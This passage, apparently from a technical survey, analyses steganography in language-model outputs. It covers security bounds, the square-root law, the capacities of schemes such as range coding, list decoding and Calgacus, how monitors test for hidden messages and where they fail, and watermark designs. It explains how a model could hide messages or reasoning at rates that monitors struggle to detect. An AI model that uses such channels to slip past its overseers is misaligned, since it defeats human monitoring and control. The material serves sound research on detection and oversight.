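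The bound does not apply to a sender who can compute the probabilities, because that sender can use a coupling to select suitable tokens directly. Hopper and colleagues proved that anyone who can send hidden messages securely can also draw samples from the source, so the ability to sample is the minimum requirement. They call the sampling step the weakest point of their constructions, because the proofs need independent draws from the same starting point. A person who writes another draft may not be able to forget the previous one, but a program can restart a language model from the same text as often as needed.

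### Receivers whose probabilities differ slightly

The receiver also has to know the probabilities. In the coupling method, the receiver repeats the sender's calculations, and a small difference at one token can cause errors in everything decoded after it. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. That order varies between chips, so the sender and receiver can compute slightly different probabilities.

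*STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested whether hidden messages could be decoded when the sender and receiver ran the same model on different types of Nvidia chip. The messages were hidden in comments on news articles, generated by three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The two chips' next-token distributions differed by 0.8 to 1.4 percent in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. No token position had exactly the same probabilities on both chips. Two hiding schemes that need exact probabilities, one of them provably secure, delivered every message when the receiver used the same chip as the sender, and none when it used the other type.

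Decoding can fail even on a single chip. When the receiver processed the finished text in one pass instead of token by token, one scheme lost every message and the other lost about 99 percent of them. The first scheme recovered only five to seven bits correctly before decoding failed.

The visible comments were as good as usual, so a quality check would have found nothing. Using 64-bit numbers for both encoding and decoding restored decoding on the chips that Fleshman tested, but it was slow and changed the comments' statistics. A monitor with both the 64-bit and the usual 16-bit version of the model could tell which one had written the comments after reading enough of them. Fleshman also built a scheme that tolerates such numerical differences and keeps its output practically indistinguishable from the model's ordinary text, so the difficulty isn't fundamental.

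### How small mismatches add up

The email sign-off that is "Thanks" 60 percent of the time and "Cheers" 40 percent of the time shows how quickly a slight mismatch becomes visible. A sender who forces a full bit into each sign-off makes the two equally common. The divergence is

0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits.

Over 1,000 independent choices of this kind, it adds up to 29 bits.

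Cachin gives a bound that also covers monitors that sometimes accuse innocent senders. If α is the rate of false accusations and β is the share of stegotexts that the monitor misses, then

α × log₂( α/(1 − β) ) + (1 − α) × log₂( (1 − α)/β ) ≤ D,

where D is the total divergence. The left side is the divergence between the monitor's verdicts on covertext and its verdicts on stegotext. Since the monitor bases its verdict on the text, the verdicts can't differ more than the texts do.

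With both error rates at 10 percent, the left side is 2.5 bits, so any monitor needs at least 88 sign-offs to achieve those rates. A monitor that only counts how often "Thanks" appears needs about 160. With 1,000 sign-offs, a monitor that accuses the sender whenever fewer than 550 of them are "Thanks" makes each kind of mistake in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

The sender gains very little from taking this risk. With long ciphertexts, a coupling can hide about 971 bits in 1,000 sign-offs without any divergence, and forcing a full bit into each sign-off adds only 29 more.

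Rounding can cause much smaller mismatches. Fleshman calculates that one common scheme, using 32-bit numbers with the model Qwen2.5, can never produce some of the model's rarest tokens. Their combined probability is 1.7 in a million at each step, so ordinary text contains one of them about every 600,000 tokens, while the scheme's stegotext never does. A reader would not notice their absence, but a monitor that had checked several million tokens could flag it as suspicious.

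The text also has to end as the model's normal output would. According to Fleshman, several provably secure schemes stop when the message is complete, which is rarely where the model would have stopped. A comment that breaks off mid-sentence reads worse and is easier to spot. The sender can avoid this by letting the model finish the text normally, which adds some tokens that carry no message.

### The square-root law

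A sender whose model is slightly wrong can make detection harder by spreading the message over a longer text, but the amount that can be hidden safely grows much more slowly than the text. Ross Anderson suspected in 1996 that the safe number of hidden bits per symbol "might even tend to zero", and Andrew Ker first proved a law of this kind in 2006. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) derives it from the KL divergence in a few lines.

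The covertext consists of *n* independent symbols, each of which is a 1 with probability *p*. The sender replaces *m* of them, in places that look random to the monitor, with message symbols that are 1 with a different probability *q*. The overall probability of a 1 then becomes

*p* + (*m*/*n*)(*q* − *p*).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and can't go below zero, so it is flat at that point, and a small error raises it only in proportion to the square of the error. Each symbol contributes about

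(*m*/*n*)² × (*p* − *q*)² / ( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln 2 ) bits.

Multiplying by the *n* symbols gives the total:

D ≈ (*m*²/*n*) × (*p* − *q*)² / ( 2*p*(1 − *p*) ln 2 ).

To keep D constant, the sender has to keep *m*²/*n* constant, so the message length *m* can grow only in proportion to √*n*.

For the sign-offs, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, so D is about 0.03 × *m*²/*n*. If the sender keeps D at 0.1 bits, a monitor that makes both kinds of mistake equally often will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time. The sender can then hide 58 bits in 1,000 sign-offs and 577 in 100,000, so 100 times as much text holds only about 10 times as many hidden bits.

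If the sender lets *m* grow faster than √*n*, counting "Thanks" will eventually expose the hidden message. The message lowers the expected count by *m*/10, while chance alone moves the count by about √*n*/2, so the drop comes to stand out from the chance variation, however small it was at first.

Filler also proves the law for sources in which each symbol depends on the one before. A sender who encodes part of the message in the choice of which symbols to change can raise the limit to about √*n* × log *n*, which still grows more slowly than the length of the text. The sender and receiver also need a secret key to agree on which symbols to change, and Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, explains that the law holds only if this key grows at least in proportion to the message.

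The law also fits real images, whose pixels are far from independent. In *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested three hiding methods against four detectors and found that the results closely matched the law. In one of these experiments, which Filler reprints, the largest message that kept a detector's error rate constant grew in proportion to the image size raised to the power of about 0.53, compared with 0.5 for an exact square root.

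Whether the law applies to a language model depends on what the monitor compares the output with. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises treating the law with caution, because under other assumptions senders can hide a fixed number of bits per symbol. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) attributes one such result to the sender's ability to write the covertext. A model that hides messages in its own kind of text has this ability. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) points out that nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs and other digital media, so practical schemes for them are imperfect and subject to the law.

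A sender can also hide less than the square-root law allows. The derivation assumes that the sender can leave most symbols unchanged, but someone who generates a whole text with a slightly wrong model makes a small error at every token. The divergence then grows in proportion to the length of the text, even if it carries only one hidden bit, so writing more only makes detection easier.

### Secret keys and limited computing power

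If the sender and receiver shared no secret key, the monitor could decode the text just as the receiver does. A sender who wants protection against a monitor with unlimited computing power needs a long key. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (Kiayias, Raekow and colleagues, 2009) describes a scheme with this protection for senders who can only draw samples. The key's length is proportional to the message's length, plus a small amount that depends on the number of possible symbols. The paper then shows how to stretch a short key into a long one, as an ordinary cipher does.

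A stretched key protects only against monitors with limited computing power. Hopper and colleagues define this weaker guarantee through a game. The monitor chooses a hidden message, receives either stegotext carrying it or ordinary covertext, and has to say which it received. The monitor's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "stegotext" when given stegotext and how often it does so when given covertext. A scheme is computationally secure if no monitor with a feasible amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

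They proved that a sender who can draw samples can achieve this if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems very hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

Computational security also limits any loss of task quality to what no feasible test can measure, because a monitor could use a measurable drop to recognise stegotext. If someone later breaks the cipher, old messages may be revealed, but the quality of the texts that carried them doesn't change.

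*Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper) shows that a sender and receiver can hide messages without a shared secret under standard cryptographic assumptions, but not against a monitor with unlimited computing power. The receiver publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message only the receiver can decrypt. If the encrypted message looks like random bits, the sender can hide it by drawing samples. Two parties who have never met can also agree on a secret key through innocent-looking messages.

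Publishing a key may itself look suspicious, although only the receiver has to do it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) cites a recent method by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that needs no published keys but doesn't stop an impostor from inserting messages.

Two copies of a language model share billions of weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. These weights don't count as a secret key if the monitor is the developer, who also has them. A hiding rule somewhere in the weights might still be hard to find, but the proofs don't cover that kind of secrecy.

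### Monitors that do more than watch

The proofs of perfect security assume that the monitor only reads the output. A monitor that rewords the output, or runs the model again to check it, may destroy or expose a message that reading alone would not reveal.

The monitor can also test the receiver. Von Ahn and Hopper consider a warden who inserts his own texts and watches for a reaction. When the receiver's key is public, anyone can write a valid stegotext, so a receiver who acts on the warden's hidden instructions reveals that he is decoding hidden messages. They designed a protocol that withstands this probing, but the basic public-key scheme doesn't guarantee that protection.

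### How large a quality loss has to be before it shows

A sender who accepts some divergence may also lose some quality, but the divergence limits the loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the average of a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(D × ln 2 / 2), where D is the divergence in bits. A divergence of 0.029 bits therefore allows a change of at most about 0.1. When readers rated "Thanks" 10 and "Cheers" 5, forcing a full bit into the sign-off lowered the average from 8 to 7.5. That drop is a tenth of the five-point range, which is about the most the inequality allows.

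Detecting a loss like this in a rating of sign-offs is easy. Measuring a small loss on a task that a model sometimes fails anyway takes far more data. Imagine that an honest model answers 80 percent of test questions correctly and that hiding lowers this to 79 percent. The monitor scores *n* independent answers from each. The standard error of the difference between the two results, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

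√( (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21)/*n* ) = √(0.3259/*n*).

To raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, the monitor has to ignore differences smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To catch a real drop 80 percent of the time, it needs the true difference to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above this threshold. One percentage point must therefore equal 2.80 standard errors:

0.01 = 2.80 × √(0.3259/*n*), so *n* ≈ 25,600.

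The monitor needs about 25,600 answers from each model, or more than 51,000 in all. Detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent would take only about 290 from each, while detecting a drop to 79.9 percent would take about 2.5 million from each.

Better test designs require fewer answers. A monitor that knows the honest model's exact accuracy needs only about 12,700 answers from the suspected model. Giving both models the same questions can help even more, because differences in question difficulty cancel out. If one model is right and the other wrong on 5 percent of the questions, about 3,900 questions are enough to detect the one-point drop.

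The sender can raise the monitor's required sample size again by hiding messages less often. If hiding a message lowers accuracy by one percentage point but only one answer in ten carries a message, the average drop is a tenth of a point. A monitor that can't tell which answers carry messages then needs a hundred times as many answers as it would if they all did. As in the square-root law, chance variation in the number of correct answers out of *n* grows with √*n*, so hiding messages can cause a number of extra errors proportional to √*n* without standing out.

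Even a real drop in accuracy doesn't prove that hiding information caused it, because further training or a different prompt could easily move a model's accuracy by a point.

### When the monitor has no trusted reference

All these tests compare suspected output with honest output. Anwar and colleagues argue that nobody can collect samples known to be honest from a model that might hide its own thoughts. Using another model's output as the reference may not work either, since normal reasoning varies greatly between models and training methods.

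The security proofs compare output containing hidden messages with the model's output distribution without them. If training taught a model to hide part of its reasoning from the start, no such distribution exists for that model. Its ordinary output is already stegotext, so comparing it with itself gives a divergence of zero. A monitor looking for a loss of quality also lacks a baseline for how well the same model would have done without hiding.

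Anwar and colleagues propose comparing readers instead of texts. They give the suspicious text to the suspected receiver and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, then measure how much the text helps each with a task. They call the difference the steganographic gap. If reading the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 80 percent and the trusted model's from 50 to 60 percent, the gap is 20 percentage points, so two thirds of the text's benefit is available only to the receiver.

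This can work even when the text is perfectly secure, because a useful message has to affect what the receiver does. But it requires a trusted reader instead of trusted text, and a gap between the two readers' performance may only mean that the receiver is the better reader. The monitor also has to choose the right task, because the gap will be zero if the hidden message is about something else.

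## How many bits fit at a fixed quality: calculation and measurement

Covert capacity is the largest average number of hidden bits an output can carry. It depends on what the sender must leave unchanged, and for language models it ranges from zero to several bits per token.

### Two definitions of covert capacity

A sender who wants to avoid detection by a statistical test has to leave the whole output distribution unchanged. The capacity is then the entropy of the output given the prompt, and a coupling with long ciphertexts can nearly reach it.

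A sender that only has to maintain quality has more freedom. It can use any output distribution whose average quality reaches the required level, so capacity is the highest entropy among those distributions. Suppose readers like the email sign-offs "Thanks" and "Cheers" equally, and the model writes them 60 and 40 percent of the time. A sign-off can carry 0.97 bits under the first definition and 1 bit under the second, because the second lets the sender use both equally often.

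At the model's existing quality, the second capacity is at least as high as the first, because the sender can choose the model's own distribution.

### The highest entropy at a given quality

Write q(t) for the quality of an answer t. Among all distributions with a given average quality, the one with the highest entropy gives each answer the probability

G(t) = exp(β × q(t)) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of exp(β × q(t)) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. β sets how strongly the sender favours good answers. At β = 0 all answers are equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best ones.

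To see why nothing beats G, take any other distribution P with the same average quality. Its divergence from G is

D(P‖G) = −H(P) − Σ P(t) × log₂ G(t).

Since log₂ G(t) equals β × q(t) / ln 2 − log₂ Z, the sum on the right depends on P only through its average quality. G has the same average quality, so putting G in place of P in that sum changes nothing, and −Σ G(t) × log₂ G(t) is simply H(G). Therefore

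D(P‖G) = H(G) − H(P).

Divergence is never negative, so H(P) can't exceed H(G). If P has a higher average quality than G, the sum is smaller, so H(P) still can't exceed H(G).

Take a model that can give four answers, of quality 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.5. This table shows the best the sender can do at several levels of average quality:

| β | Shares of the four answers | Average quality | Capacity in bits |
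|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 46.8%, 46.8%, 6.3%, under 0.01% | 0.994 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 42.1%, 42.1%, 15.5%, 0.3% | 0.983 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 37.2%, 37.2%, 22.6%, 3.1% | 0.962 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 25% each | 0.85 | 2 |

For β = 10, the weights relative to the best answers are 1, 1, e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻⁵ = 0.007, which add up to 2.375. Dividing each weight by that total gives the shares in the table. The average quality is 0.842 × 1 + 0.155 × 0.9 + 0.003 × 0.5 ≈ 0.983, and the entropy of the four shares is 1.49 bits.

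A sender who must keep quality perfect can therefore hide one bit by choosing between the two best answers. A text with 100 such independent choices could carry 100 bits with no loss of quality, or 149 bits with a loss of less than 2 percent.

The sender gains the most bits per unit of quality lost when the loss is small. Losing the first 0.006 of quality adds 0.28 bits, whereas losing 0.112 in the last step of the table adds only 0.30. Hiding more than one bit does lower this sender's quality, as intuition suggests, but the loss starts out very small. On a test where an honest model gets 80 percent of the questions right, a monitor would need about 70,000 answers from each model to detect a drop of 0.6 percentage points.

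### Extra capacity shows up as divergence

Real models give some answers more often than others that are equally good. Suppose this model gives its four answers 70, 20, 8 and 2 percent of the time, although the first two are equally good. Its average quality is 0.982 and its entropy is 1.23 bits. The best distribution with the same average quality has an entropy of 1.51 bits, so a sender can gain 0.28 bits per answer, largely by using the second answer as often as the first.

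If P is the model's own distribution and G is the sender's, the left side of the equation D(P‖G) = H(G) − H(P) is Cachin's divergence between covertext and stegotext. The extra 0.28 bits of capacity therefore add exactly 0.28 bits of divergence. A monitor that knows P would need at least ten answers to keep both of its error rates at 10 percent.

By the same equation, when a sender uses "Thanks" and "Cheers" equally often, the number of bits gained exactly equals the divergence. This is the case β = 0, where the sender treats all outputs as equally good.

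### When only one answer is best

If a task has a single best answer, a sender who insists on perfect quality must always give it and can hide nothing.

Allowing a slight loss of quality makes the channel usable again. If one answer has quality 1 and another has quality 0.9, giving the second answer 5 percent of the time lowers the average quality to 0.995 and creates 0.29 bits of entropy.

People who sample a model's outputs often accept losses of this kind even when nothing is hidden. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, and at each step the correct figure has a probability of 99 percent and a single wrong one has the remaining 1 percent. Always picking the most likely token gets every calculation right, while sampling gets all 20 steps right only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent of the time. The 20 sampled figures have about 1.6 bits of entropy, which a perfectly secure scheme could use to carry a message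 without making more mistakes than ordinary sampling does.

Hiding the message therefore doesn't reduce accuracy relative to the same model with sampling switched on. Accuracy is 18 percentage points lower than when the model runs with sampling switched off, and all of that drop comes from the randomness that the hiding method needs.

A sender that only has to protect quality can avoid these mistakes by getting every figure right and hiding 20 bits in the choice of "so" or "therefore" to introduce each step. Anyone who knows that the model normally writes "so" every time can see the change in style.

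### Early tests on text, speech and images

In 2023, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their coupling method on four kinds of output: GPT-2 text that continued Wikipedia passages, synthetic speech, colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and random noise as a reference. In each case they sent encrypted 80-bit messages and measured how much output this took.

On text, speech and images, the coupling method used a larger share of the available entropy than three rival methods, even though it was the only one that left the distribution unchanged. This result came from using blocks of 20 bits, which made the coupling calculations much slower than running the model. With blocks of 10 bits, the calculations took about a tenth of the model's running time, but the output carried less hidden information.

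The paper's most striking figure is wrong. It puts the capacity of a 30-second voicemail at 225 kilobytes. The speech model had an entropy of 0.35 bits per audio sample and produced 24,000 samples per second, so the limit is

0.35 × 24,000 × 30 = 252,000 bits,

or 252 kilobits, which is 31.5 kilobytes. Hiding 225 kilobytes would take 2.5 bits per sample, about seven times the entropy. A figure of 225 kilobits would be 89 percent of the limit, so the paper probably confused bits with bytes. Half a minute of speech could still carry a small compressed image.

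### Newer schemes use nearly all the entropy

Older schemes waste capacity because they read whole bits from each token. A token with a probability of 0.3 conveys 1.74 bits and one with a probability of 0.9 conveys 0.15 bits, but the receiver gets only one bit from the first and none from the second. *Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that collects these fractions over several tokens until they add up to whole bits.

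*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* treats the entire message as one large number, and each token narrows the range in which that number can lie. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* keeps a list of up to about a million candidate messages and strikes out those that don't fit each new token. The results were as follows:

| Scheme and model | Entropy per token | Hidden bits per token | Share of entropy used | Perplexity with and without a message |
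|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Range Coding*, GPT-2 | 5.93 | 5.93 | 100% | 82.8 and 81.1 |
| *Range Coding*, OPT-1.3b | 4.67 | 4.70 | 101% | 72.7 and 74.1 |
| *Range Coding*, Llama-2-7b | 3.52 | 3.57 | 101% | 75.2 and 75.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, ChatGLM2 | 1.74 | 1.71 | 98% | 5.98 and 5.97 |
| Bai and colleagues, Llama 2 | 2.41 | 2.37 | 98% | 6.71 and 6.72 |
| Bai and colleagues, Mistral | 1.60 | 1.40 | 87% | 2.98 and 2.86 |
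| *List Decoding*, Mistral | 0.80 | 0.79 | 98% | 2.11 and 2.34 |
| *List Decoding*, Qwen2 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99% | 3.81 and 3.52 |
| *List Decoding*, Llama3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99% | 1.86 and 1.86 |

Perplexity, the usual measure of fluency, is low when a language model gives each token of a text a high probability. The perplexities are comparable only within a study, because the texts and the scoring differ between studies. Shares above 100 percent are sampling noise.

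Hiding a message made no consistent difference to perplexity. In the range-coding study, three people also tried to tell 250 texts with messages from 250 without, for each model. They were right 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Trained detectors did no better against range coding or list decoding.

These tests measured fluency, variety and detectability, but not whether the answers were correct. The argument about correctness relies on the proof that an unchanged distribution leaves every average score unchanged. The measurements add evidence that working programs come close to leaving the distribution unchanged.

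Group, one of the seven older schemes in the list-decoding study, is provably secure in theory, but its program produced text with higher perplexity than ordinary sampling on all three models: 2.99 against 2.34 on Mistral, 4.43 against 3.52 on Qwen2 and 2.11 against 1.86 on Llama3. The difference may be due to chance or to a flaw in the program that changed the model's probabilities.

The 2023 coupling method performed poorly in these later comparisons. In the range-coding study, it carried 4.16 bits per token on GPT-2, or 71 percent of the entropy. Pang and Bai (2025) ran it on newer models in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, where it took 3.5 to 5.9 seconds per token, compared with about 0.03 seconds for ordinary sampling. The receiver recovered only 88 percent of the bits correctly on Mistral and 84 percent on Llama3, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues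 had reported fewer than one error per million bits in their own tests.

Newer schemes need far less extra computation. List decoding added no measurable time per token, despite its long list of candidates.

Pang and Bai also showed that a sender doesn't need to see the model's probabilities. Their scheme works with any model service that accepts a random seed and returns a token. The sender requests a token for each candidate message, using a different seed each time, then sends the one drawn for the true message. The scheme carried 0.90 bits per token on Mistral, 1.88 on Qwen2 and 0.66 on Llama3, more than 90 percent of the entropy in each case. The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of bits per token, but each token carries so few bits that this hardly matters here.

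### Why newer and tuned models leave less room

Schemes can now use a larger share of the entropy in model outputs, but that entropy has fallen, partly because models have become better at prediction. Under ordinary sampling with the same prompts, entropy per token was 5.86 bits for GPT-2, 4.59 for OPT-1.3b and 3.46 for Llama-2-7b. None of these three models had gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

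Models that answer chat instructions give far fewer bits per token. In the list-decoding study, ordinary sampling gave 0.82 for Mistral, 1.56 for Qwen2 and 0.62 for Llama3. Instruction tuning is a likely reason, but these models are also newer, and answering a question leaves less freedom than continuing a web page from its first ten words.

The prompt and the settings can matter as much as the model. *STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.48 bits per token for Qwen2, more than twice the figure in the list-decoding study. Bai and colleagues saw a trend towards lower entropy in newer models, but their figures do not fall steadily. They report 1.72 bits for ChatGLM2, 2.42 for the slightly later Llama 2 and 1.60 for Mistral.

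Theory suggests that tuning reduces entropy. A common form of tuning rewards good answers and penalises divergence from the original model. Ideally, it multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the formula for G, weighted by the original model's probabilities. Putting more weight on reward in training makes β larger and usually leaves less entropy.

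When they run the model, developers can narrow the choice further by lowering the temperature, *T*. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 percent become about 73, 18, 4.5 and 4.5 percent, and the entropy falls from 1.75 to 1.19 bits.

Lowering the temperature removes proportionally more entropy from tokens that were already predictable. If the two possible tokens have probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, halving the temperature cuts the entropy from 0.08 to 0.0015 bits, a factor of more than fifty. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely token, so no entropy remains.

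Another common setting, top-p, restricts sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to *p*. Qi and colleagues measured its effect on Dream, a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Dream's entropy was 7.78 bits per token with no restriction, 6.54 with *p* at 0.98 and 4.20 with *p* at 0.90, a drop of almost half. Their scheme for hiding information gives up nearly all of this capacity so that the hidden information survives edits to the text, and it carries less than 0.1 bits per token.

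In mathematics and code, many tokens have only one sensible choice. For example, only one number is correct after "7 × 8 =", and an open bracket must be closed. The remaining choices are in variable names, comments, the order of independent steps and the prose that explains those steps.

### From bits per token to a 500-token answer

A 500-token answer is roughly a page of English. The first four rows below are measured rates multiplied by 500. The last two are calculations for an extreme case where every token is as predictable as "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

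| Text | Hidden bits per token | Hidden bits in 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, continuing web text | 3.57 | 1,785 |
| Qwen2, answering chat instructions | 1.60 | 799 |
| Mistral, answering chat instructions | 0.79 | 396 |
| Llama3, answering chat instructions | 0.67 | 336 |
| Every token 99 percent predictable | 0.08 | 40 |
| The same text at a temperature of 0.5 | 0.0015 | Less than 1 |

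The 336 bits in an answer from Llama3 amount to 42 characters in a standard encoding, enough for a short sentence. With 40 bits, a sender can't spell out much, but can pick one of about a trillion messages agreed on with the receiver in advance.

A realistic answer to a mathematics or programming question falls between these extremes. If 400 of its tokens are 99 percent predictable and the other 100 each have two equally likely wordings, it can carry about 132 bits. The explanation would carry 100 of those bits, so a developer who asks for only the solution would remove most of the capacity.

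Long outputs make up for low rates. An AI agent that writes 100,000 tokens of predictable text at 0.08 bits per token could hide 8,000 bits, or a kilobyte. The chat models in the table date from 2024 or earlier and have around seven or eight billion parameters. If output entropy has kept falling since then, the rates for current models will be lower, but their outputs have also grown longer.

### What happens above the entropy limit

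Some schemes hide more bits than the model's entropy allows, so they have to change its distribution. *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that checks the entropy of the eight most likely tokens at each step. If it is at least 1.8 bits, the sender uses three message bits to pick one of the eight. Otherwise the program samples normally and hides nothing.

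The rule makes all eight tokens equally likely, however unequal they were before. Suppose their probabilities were 58, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 percent, an entropy of 1.87 bits. Under the rule, the probability of the most likely token falls from 58 to 12.5 percent, and that of each of the two least likely tokens rises from 1 to 12.5 percent.

At the threshold of 1.8 bits, the sender hides 1.2 bits more than the entropy, which requires a divergence of at least 1.2 bits. Under Cachin's bound, a monitor could then reduce both its error rates to 10 percent after three tokens, compared with 88 sign-offs when a sender forces a full bit into each one.

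The effect on quality depends on whether the less likely tokens are worse or just less common. Jiang and colleagues report about three times the capacity of mainstream schemes with text of comparable quality. They also acknowledge that choosing among more tokens raises capacity but lowers text quality, because the sender has to use less likely tokens.

*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* presents Calgacus, a method that seems to go much further, since it hides a complete text in another with the same number of tokens. Specifying an arbitrary token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. A meaningful hidden text needs far fewer bits per token, because a language model can predict much of it.

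Calgacus exploits this predictability. The sender runs a language model over the secret text and notes the rank of each token in the model's list of likely continuations. In one example, a secret political text begins "The current government has repeatedly failed", and its tokens have ranks 1, 69, 77, 1, 40 and 3. The sender then gives the model a secret prompt about roast boar and writes the first most likely token, then the 69th, then the 77th, and so on, which produces a recipe. A receiver who knows the prompt can recover the ranks from the recipe and use them to rebuild the political text.

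The method's inventors compared the probabilities Llama 3 gave to such fakes and to 1,000 real Reddit posts, all cut to 85 tokens. The fakes fell within the range of the real posts, so they were plausible by this measure. But they were on average less probable than the texts they concealed, and the same difference appeared in a second language model's probabilities.

Quality drops because the ranks come from one text but are used to choose the tokens of another. After "Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 percent. The sender can write "Caesar" only if the next rank is 1, and in a magazine article that the inventors analysed, only about 40 percent of the tokens had that rank. Otherwise the sender must write something else after "Julius", while some of the 1s are used where several continuations would have worked equally well.

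The advantage disappears when the model can't predict the secret. The inventors used Calgacus to hide a hash, a random-looking string of 32 characters that contains 128 bits. The resulting cooking text has 17 words, so each word had to carry about 7.5 bits, more than the 5.93 bits of entropy per token that GPT-2 had in the range-coding tests. The text begins "The recipe written from deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages".

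## Quality tests of watermarked text

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets someone with a secret key recognise a text as a model's output. It can help identify fake news, or homework that a student didn't write. Companies don't want watermarks to make their models' answers worse, so researchers have tested how watermarks affect quality, in one case on millions of answers to real users.

Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) note in *MarkMyWords* that a watermark can be seen as steganography with a one-bit message. The detector tests only whether the mark is present and usually needs a whole passage to do it, so most watermarks use very little of the text's capacity. It normally has the text but not the prompt, so it can't recompute the model's probabilities as the receiver does in the coupling method.

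The sampling program, rather than the model, adds the watermark. Quality tests therefore measure how hiding information affects the text, but they can't show whether a model could hide information on its own.

### Favouring some tokens over others

The design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) changes the model's probabilities. In its strictest version, the program takes three steps for each token:

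1. Turn the previous token into a number with a hash function, which gives random-looking results but always the same result for the same token.
2. Use that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list of equal size.
3. Pick the next token from the green list only.

The detector rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists uses green tokens about half the time. If *G* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the detector computes

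z = 2(*G* − *T*/2) / √*T*,

which measures how far the count lies above one half, in standard deviations. Sixteen green tokens in a row give a z of 4, and a detector with that threshold wrongly flags about three ordinary texts in 100,000.

The strict version damages predictable text. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but half of all possible splits would put "Obama" on the red list and force the model to write something else.

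A softer version adds a fixed bonus to the scores of green tokens, rather than forbidding red ones, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. A bonus of 2 multiplies the green tokens' probabilities by e² ≈ 7.4, and the program then rescales all probabilities to add up to 1. Green tokens that start with half of the probability end up with 88 percent, while a single red token that starts with 99 percent keeps at least 93 percent. The watermark therefore has the most effect where the model has many good options.

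Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this bonus on 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average instead of 100, and the detector identified 98.4 percent of the texts as watermarked. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy.

A fall in a token's probability from 99 to 93 percent is still a problem if all the alternatives are wrong. In the earlier 20-step calculation, each step had a correct figure with a probability of 99 percent and a wrong one with 1 percent. In half of the steps, both figures are on the same list, and their probabilities don't change. In a quarter, only the correct figure is green, and its probability rises to 99.9 percent. In the remaining quarter, only the wrong figure is green, and the correct figure's probability falls to 93.1 percent. The correct figure's average probability is 97.7 percent, so the model gets all 20 steps right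 63 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without the watermark.

### Replacing the sampler's random numbers

The watermark in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It takes the random numbers used for sampling from a secret list that the detector also has.

For the email sign-off, the program takes the next number on the list, which lies between 0 and 1, and writes "Thanks" if it is at most 0.6. The numbers are random, so the program writes "Thanks" with a probability of exactly 60 percent, as it would without the watermark. As long as the program never reuses any part of the list, the watermark doesn't change the probability of the whole text either.

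The detector doesn't need the 0.6 threshold. In watermarked emails, the list's numbers average 0.3 where the email uses "Thanks" and 0.8 where it uses "Cheers". In emails that someone wrote without the list, both averages are about 0.5.

When text is predictable, this design makes the watermark harder to detect but does not lower quality. If "Thanks" had a probability of 99 percent, almost any number would produce it, so the word would be very weak evidence of a watermark. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect the watermark in 35 tokens of text from OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B. When Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, answered typical requests, they could detect it in only about a quarter of the answers, even though the median answer was about 100 tokens long.

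### A watermark that only the key reveals

A secret list eventually runs out, and reusing it makes answers repeat. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) avoid this problem in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They call a watermark undetectable if it is computationally secure, much as Hopper and colleagues defined it, even against someone who can send many prompts of their choice and compare the answers with the unmarked model's. Such a watermark can't cause a measurable loss of quality.

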